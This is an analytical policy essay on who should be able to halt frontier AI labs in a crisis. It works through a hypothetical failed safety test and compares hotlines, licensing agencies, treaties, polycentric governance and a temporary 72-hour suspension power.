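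American and Soviet officials faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons and were at least as secretive about them. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of certain missile launches. The launch notices gave dates and places but did not explain how the missiles worked. Both sides could watch launches by radar and satellite, so the notices revealed little that the other side would not have seen.

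In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that American planes were flying toward the ship only to help it. The Soviet fleet nearby could see the planes but could not tell what their orders were.

Keeping quiet can also hurt a state. In April 1986 the Soviet government tried to hide the explosion at Chernobyl, but Swedish technicians detected the radiation within two days, and the government lost much of its credibility. That September it signed a convention requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

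But governments have also ignored such duties when disclosure would have embarrassed them. In November 1979 a training tape made American computers show a massive Soviet missile attack. The United States did not warn the Soviet Union, the story reached the press within days, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain.

Sceptics of warning a rival have a stronger case with AI than with missiles. A missile launch is visible from space, but nobody outside a lab can see a safety test fail, so a warning about one could give away a real secret. How much this matters depends on how long the secret would otherwise last. If the governments planned a public statement for Saturday evening, telling Beijing at three that afternoon would give its officials only a few hours' head start. If the labs meant to keep the failure quiet for a month, the sceptics would have a better case, and Washington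 might reasonably report only what Beijing was likely to notice.

One weekend would help Chinese labs catch up only slightly. If they are six months behind, three days is less than 2 percent of the gap.

### The smallest intent both could accept

An adversary is more likely to believe a message that asks for nothing than a request to pause. The following text is the author's own, and neither government has adopted it.

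> Neither of us wants the other to mistake an AI accident for an attack. If an AI system from our country enters the other's computers without permission, or if our response to a fault could look like preparation for an attack, our duty officer will call the other's within six hours of our learning of it. The caller will describe what the other side may see and explain what it does not mean. The officer who answers will pass this on at once to someone who can act on it. Neither side has to stop work, admit fault or describe a model.

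The text has a purpose and a rule, but its end state is only that nobody has panicked. It doesn't mention slowing down, which Beijing has rejected and Bessent has left out. Washington and Beijing would probably still object that their own spies break into foreign computers. The text covers accidents, and a government that wants to hide an operation behind an accident will do so with or without it. A six-hour limit gives each state a reason to make its companies report quickly, since it can't pass on what it doesn't know.

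Suppose the host government is the United States and the rival state is China. The panel reads out its notice at 1 p.m. on Saturday in California, which in winter is 5 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing. The American duty officer calls his Chinese counterpart, whom he usually calls on Tuesdays. He says that a safety test used by American labs has a fault, and that some labs may switch off models and move work between data centres. He also says that these steps have no military purpose and that no one is known to have been harmed.

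He could also say which version of the test failed, because the Chinese labs may use it too. The text doesn't require this, but a Chinese model that misbehaves can do damage in America, so telling them would help the American side. Whether his superiors allow it may depend on the state of the chip dispute that week.

The Chinese officer thanks him and promises nothing. Chinese labs keep selling all weekend, and Lab E's chief executive will certainly object to this. If a tenth of the $214 million that the five labs give up in three days went to Chinese companies, those companies would gain about $21 million, which the labs could probably accept. At that rate, they would gain about $1.3 billion over six months, along with time to close the gap. Deconfliction may be enough for a weekend, but a pause of months would probably require China to stop as well, which a telephone line can't ensure.

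## The case for putting someone in command

A telephone line and shared intent can't force a Chinese lab to stop training or Lab E to stop selling. Some people, including executives of the companies that would receive the orders, conclude that somebody should be able to order labs to stop.

### The argument for command

1. Rivals keep a voluntary promise while it is cheap and break it when it costs most, which is during a crisis.
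2. A single rival that breaks it can endanger everyone.
3. A crisis leaves no time to negotiate over who is in charge.
4. Governments must therefore decide beforehand who can give orders, and to whom.

On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney was running the national command centre for American air traffic on his first day in the job. After hijackers flew aircraft into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, he ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land. About 4,500 did so without an accident. Some airlines had already begun to ground their own flights, but none had to ask whether its competitors would land too, or whether landing together broke competition law. Pilots obeyed because they take directions from controllers on every flight.

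Promises don't always fail when they are hardest to keep. Fourteen firms paid to rescue LTCM, and OpenAI twice stopped training after its own accidents. But the case for command only requires that promises fail often, and in autumn 2026 its supporters could point to Google. Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September. Google then rolled out four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google broke no promise, because it had never promised to hold back a release, but supporters of a law would say the trouble with endorsements is that they don't commit a company to anything.

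InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. If each of the five labs is independently 90 percent likely to stop when it should, the chance that at least one keeps selling is 41 percent. With one official who could stop all five and was right 90 percent of the time, the chance would be 10 percent. If one lab's model is enough to cause the disaster, the official could be wrong 40 percent of the time and still do slightly better than five separate boards.

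Command loses this advantage if each lab's model harms only that lab's customers. If five labs each err 10 percent of the time, an average of 0.5 labs will be selling a model they shouldn't. The average is the same if one official decides for all five and is wrong about all of them at once 10 percent of the time. Command is therefore most useful against dangers that one model can bring on everybody, such as an epidemic or an attack that spreads through computer networks. It is much less useful against bad medical advice.

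Seventy-two hours is too short to set up a command, and Congress is slower than the Allies were in giving Foch command. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) counted eleven weeks without a new law since Amodei's first essay. But even a government that already has the authority may be unable to use it, as the Coast Guard was for weeks after the BP spill.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises, because a rule agreed beforehand saves time too. But rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw, such as Lab D's with its published weights. The argument therefore supports giving someone authority only over decisions that have to bind everyone, can't wait and fall outside the rules. There may be few such decisions.

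### Whose command, and over whom

Advocates of command disagree about who should hold it. Amodei would give it to a government agency. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework under which an agency could block a dangerous model or pull it from the market, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Amodei's November principles would also let the authorities stop training.

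Such an agency would command the labs that American law can reach, but not Chinese labs, other governments or any developer below the thresholds. Amodei opposes a complete pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

Others think an agency of this kind would stop too little. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

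A government could instead run all the work as a single project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would have to take charge of building superintelligence, because start-ups could neither protect it from spies nor supply a proper chain of command. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a project, shared by several states, that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from developing it.

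A single project comes closest to unity of command, since its director could stop everything with one order. A national project leaves rival states outside and may prompt them to start their own. A shared one leaves out any state that refuses to join. In the test-failure case, it would also remove Lab B as a competitor whose own engineers could check whether Lab A had made a mistake.

The third proposal is a treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably wipe out humanity. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council and be the Council's first members.

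The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would rule out training another model on that scale. Members would enforce the treaty by tracking chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips themselves. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

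Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI, end America's lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing is worse. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would gain a couple of years. They concede that the political will for any of this doesn't exist yet.

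Washington and Beijing would share command of the Executive Council. If Washington thought a Chinese data centre was cheating and Beijing denied it, neither could outvote the other, though each could check with its own intelligence and could withdraw. The treaty also mainly covers training and research, and leaves today's models in use. It might have stopped Lab A from building its newest model, but it would give little guidance about a broken test for models already on sale.

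### What the American task force can order

As of early December 2026, the Super Intelligence Force could coordinate federal agencies, ask labs for information and make recommendations, but despite a name that suggests a command, it had no known power to order a lab to stop anything. When President Trump announced the force on 4 October, he didn't say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. It had formally adopted a charter by mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

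The charter asks the force to consider whether labs should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. So the force had no such duty to rely on when it told labs that month to report incidents. Stan quotes the warning that came with the instruction, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but someone else would have to enforce it. The force must report to the president within 120 days, by February 2027, and Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that its recommendations will cover what the government can do under its existing powers. Mint's *Trump’s big AI move* reports that Trump had promised in September not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

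Other parts of the government have acted quickly. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute.

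A president could try the same thing over the test-failure weekend, and the labs might well comply. But export law is an awkward basis for telling Lab E's engineers to stop using a model in their own offices, and officials would be improvising on the day when advocates of command want everything settled.

### The case against one command

A commander's mistake binds everyone. Amodei takes the FAA as his model, and the agency's failure over the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger. One of the aircraft crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft and let Boeing's employees do much of the checking. China grounded it the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA announced on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft,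 then grounded it on 13 March. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and may have had mixed motives, but it was right to ground the aircraft, and it could do so because it did not need the FAA's permission.

An AI licensing agency would be in a similar position in the test-failure case. It would have approved all five models based partly on the broken test, so its officials would have to decide on Friday night whether to announce that their own approvals were unsound.

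Five labs testing separately are also more likely to notice a flaw than a single central tester. If each lab has an even chance of spotting it, the chance that all five miss it is about 3 percent, against 50 percent for the central tester. The labs do worse than this if they copy one another's methods, as they did with the shared test. Even so, an agency that can order every lab to stop shouldn't be the only body looking for reasons to do so.

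Command also concentrates power. According to Freedom Bunker's report on the backlash, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. An official who can block a model because it is dangerous can also block one because its maker has annoyed the president, and secrecy about the danger would make it hard to tell which reason was the real one. The problem is worst with a single project, because its owner would control the strongest AI and could forbid any other. Rose Hadshar and colleagues at the research group Forethought concluded in 2024 that the West probably shouldn't merge its AI projects into one, mainly for this reason.

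David Sacks, a career start-up investor who preceded Jay Clayton as Trump's AI czar, objects that the rules would favour the biggest firms, which is what he means by regulatory capture. He argues that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted by VandeHei and Allen) but unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses are building. In August he compared the plans of Amodei and Hassabis to a "DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices, and predicted that models would wait in line while China won (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). A month later he asked why the labs needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

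They don't, but each is afraid to go first. Sacks's point about start-ups also doesn't fit Anthropic's June framework very well, since a company that earns $10 million a year from small custom models would fall far below the framework's thresholds. The thresholds may even be too generous, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

Sacks has a better case about who writes the rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It also set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised Amodei's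 November essay but would rather judge the company by its lobbying, Common Dreams reports. Sacks fears that an agency would burden start-ups too heavily, but the one in this draft would have been too weak to stop Anthropic.

A commander may also know too little, as the officials overseeing BP did in 2010, and labs could exploit an agency's ignorance. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that would be hard for labs to game. This objection is the easiest to answer, because governments can hire experts, as Britain has done for its AI Security Institute. But the best engineers earn far more at the labs, and an agency whose staff come from the labs and return to them is more vulnerable to regulatory capture.

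### Many centres of authority

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying people who managed without a single commander. In 1961 her husband Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues had used the word "polycentric" for a metropolitan area with many formally independent centres of decision-making. Reformers at the time thought such places chaotic and wanted to merge their small police forces. In the early 1970s Elinor Ostrom's team compared neighbourhoods around Indianapolis that had small independent departments with similar neighbourhoods that the large city force patrolled, and found that the small departments generally did as well or better. Her later work in other cities found that large organisations had an advantage in some functions, such as crime laboratories.

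Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes rivals who resemble the labs. Near Los Angeles, cities, water companies and industrial firms were pumping groundwater from a shared basin so fast that seawater was seeping in. Any user who cut back alone would have left more water for the others. One water company sued the rest, and the parties used the lawsuit to negotiate limits that took effect only once users with about 80 percent of the water rights had signed. A court-appointed watermaster reported every year how much each user had pumped. The city of Hawthorne refused to join, but the courts eventually imposed limits on it too.

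Nobody ran the basin, but its users were not simply relying on goodwill either. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to share certain features:

- It is clear who belongs and what the rules cover.
- Those who must obey the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors answer to the users, and penalties start small and grow.
- Disputes are cheap to settle.
- Governments recognise the users' right to organise, and larger bodies handle what small ones can't.

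The labs have few of these. Embedded evaluators could become the monitors, but there are no agreed penalties and no court to bind a holdout like Hawthorne, and subscribers are suing over whether the labs may agree at all. Ostrom's cases were also small, each with at most about 15,000 people in a single country, and their users learned by trial and error. A village that let too many cows onto a meadow could lower the limit the next summer, but rival labs might not get the chance to correct their rules after the worst kind of accident.

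American AI policy already has several centres of authority, and politicians disagree about how many to keep. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from setting their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In February the White House wrote to oppose a Utah AI safety bill, which then died in the state senate. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states mostly free to go further. Such a system is polycentric in Ostrom's sense. If California had the power to halt a model, it could act while Washington hesitated, as China did when it grounded the 737 MAX.

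### Less than full command

A government can create a commander whose powers expire. For example, an official might be able to suspend any model for 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless someone else renewed it. Who can renew the order matters as much as the deadline. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one over Iran every year since 1979. A court or a panel of outside testers would be a better choice to renew the order than the official who gave it.

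Another possibility is to give someone command over a single function. Foch directed the Allies' strategy but left each general his own tactics, and Sliney could land every aircraft in the country but couldn't set fares. One body could similarly decide whether an AI safety test is still valid. It would not run any lab, but if the law required a valid test for every model on sale, its decision would bind all five labs. This resembles Ostrom's crime laboratory, which served police forces that otherwise ran themselves.

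Hassabis has proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA works only because it enforces federal law under the supervision of a government agency, so an industry body without that law and supervision would be weaker. Sacks thinks the plan is a government regulator in disguise, and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national regulator was a flawed idea. If Congress supplied the law and the supervising agency, Sacks's description would be fair, though he would still have to show that such a regulator was bad.

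The mildest form of command is a convenor whom everyone knows beforehand, as the banks knew the New York Fed in 1998. The Super Intelligence Force could take on this role immediately, without new powers, if it named a duty officer and gave the labs the officer's number. In November, members of the House started a caucus intended to serve as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, according to Lau and colleagues. Its job would be to inform Congress, but Lab A's chief executive should know in advance which of the two to call.

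### The weekend under three arrangements

The table shows what would happen in the test-failure case under an agency that licenses all five labs, under an official who can suspend sales and releases for 72 hours, and under the specimen agreement alone.

| | Licensing agency | Official with a 72-hour power | Shared intent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to stop | The agency, for all five | The official, after outside testers confirm the failure | Each lab, under a rule all five accepted |
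| If Lab E refuses | Fines, a court order or the loss of its licence | A court order, perhaps too late for the weekend | Its rivals can protest or start selling again |
| Use inside the labs | The agency can stop it, if the law covers it | Continues unless the power extends to it | Continues unless the labs have amended the text |
| When models return | When the agency approves a new test | On Tuesday, unless a court or panel extends the order | When outside testers clear them |
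| Who answers for a false alarm | The agency | The official | Each board, for its own lab |
| Who remains outside | The second government and the rival state | The same | The rival state, and any lab that didn't sign |

The licensing agency is the strongest of the three once it learns of the failure. It can order withdrawals within an hour, without raising concerns that five competitors have formed a cartel. But it may learn late. Anthropic's June framework would give a lab 15 days to report a serious security incident. If Lab A took all 15, the agency would hear twelve days after the 72 hours had run out. A law that creates a commander therefore needs a much shorter reporting deadline.

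The temporary power suits a weekend emergency better than a repair that takes months. An order signed at one o'clock on Saturday lapses at one o'clock on Tuesday. By then Labs B and C should know which models have the fault, and a panel can renew the order for those alone. A false alarm costs the five labs three days of sales, as it might under an agency, but the official can't keep them off the market for months to avoid admitting a mistake. If repairing the test takes until January, someone will have to keep renewing the order, and the arrangement will end up doing a licensing agency's work without its staff.

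Shared intent is the only one of the three that the labs could adopt without a new law, although their lawyers would want the antitrust agencies to review it first. It is also the only one that could include a lab in the second government's territory on equal terms. Its weak point is still Lab E, which can keep selling and dispute what it promised. A government could add the temporary power to the shared intent and use it only against a lab that ignored a confirmed failure. The other four labs would then have less reason to fear stopping alone, and the official would have to command one company instead of five. Neither the official nor the agreement could stop a Chinese lab, so the American duty officer would still have to call Beijing.
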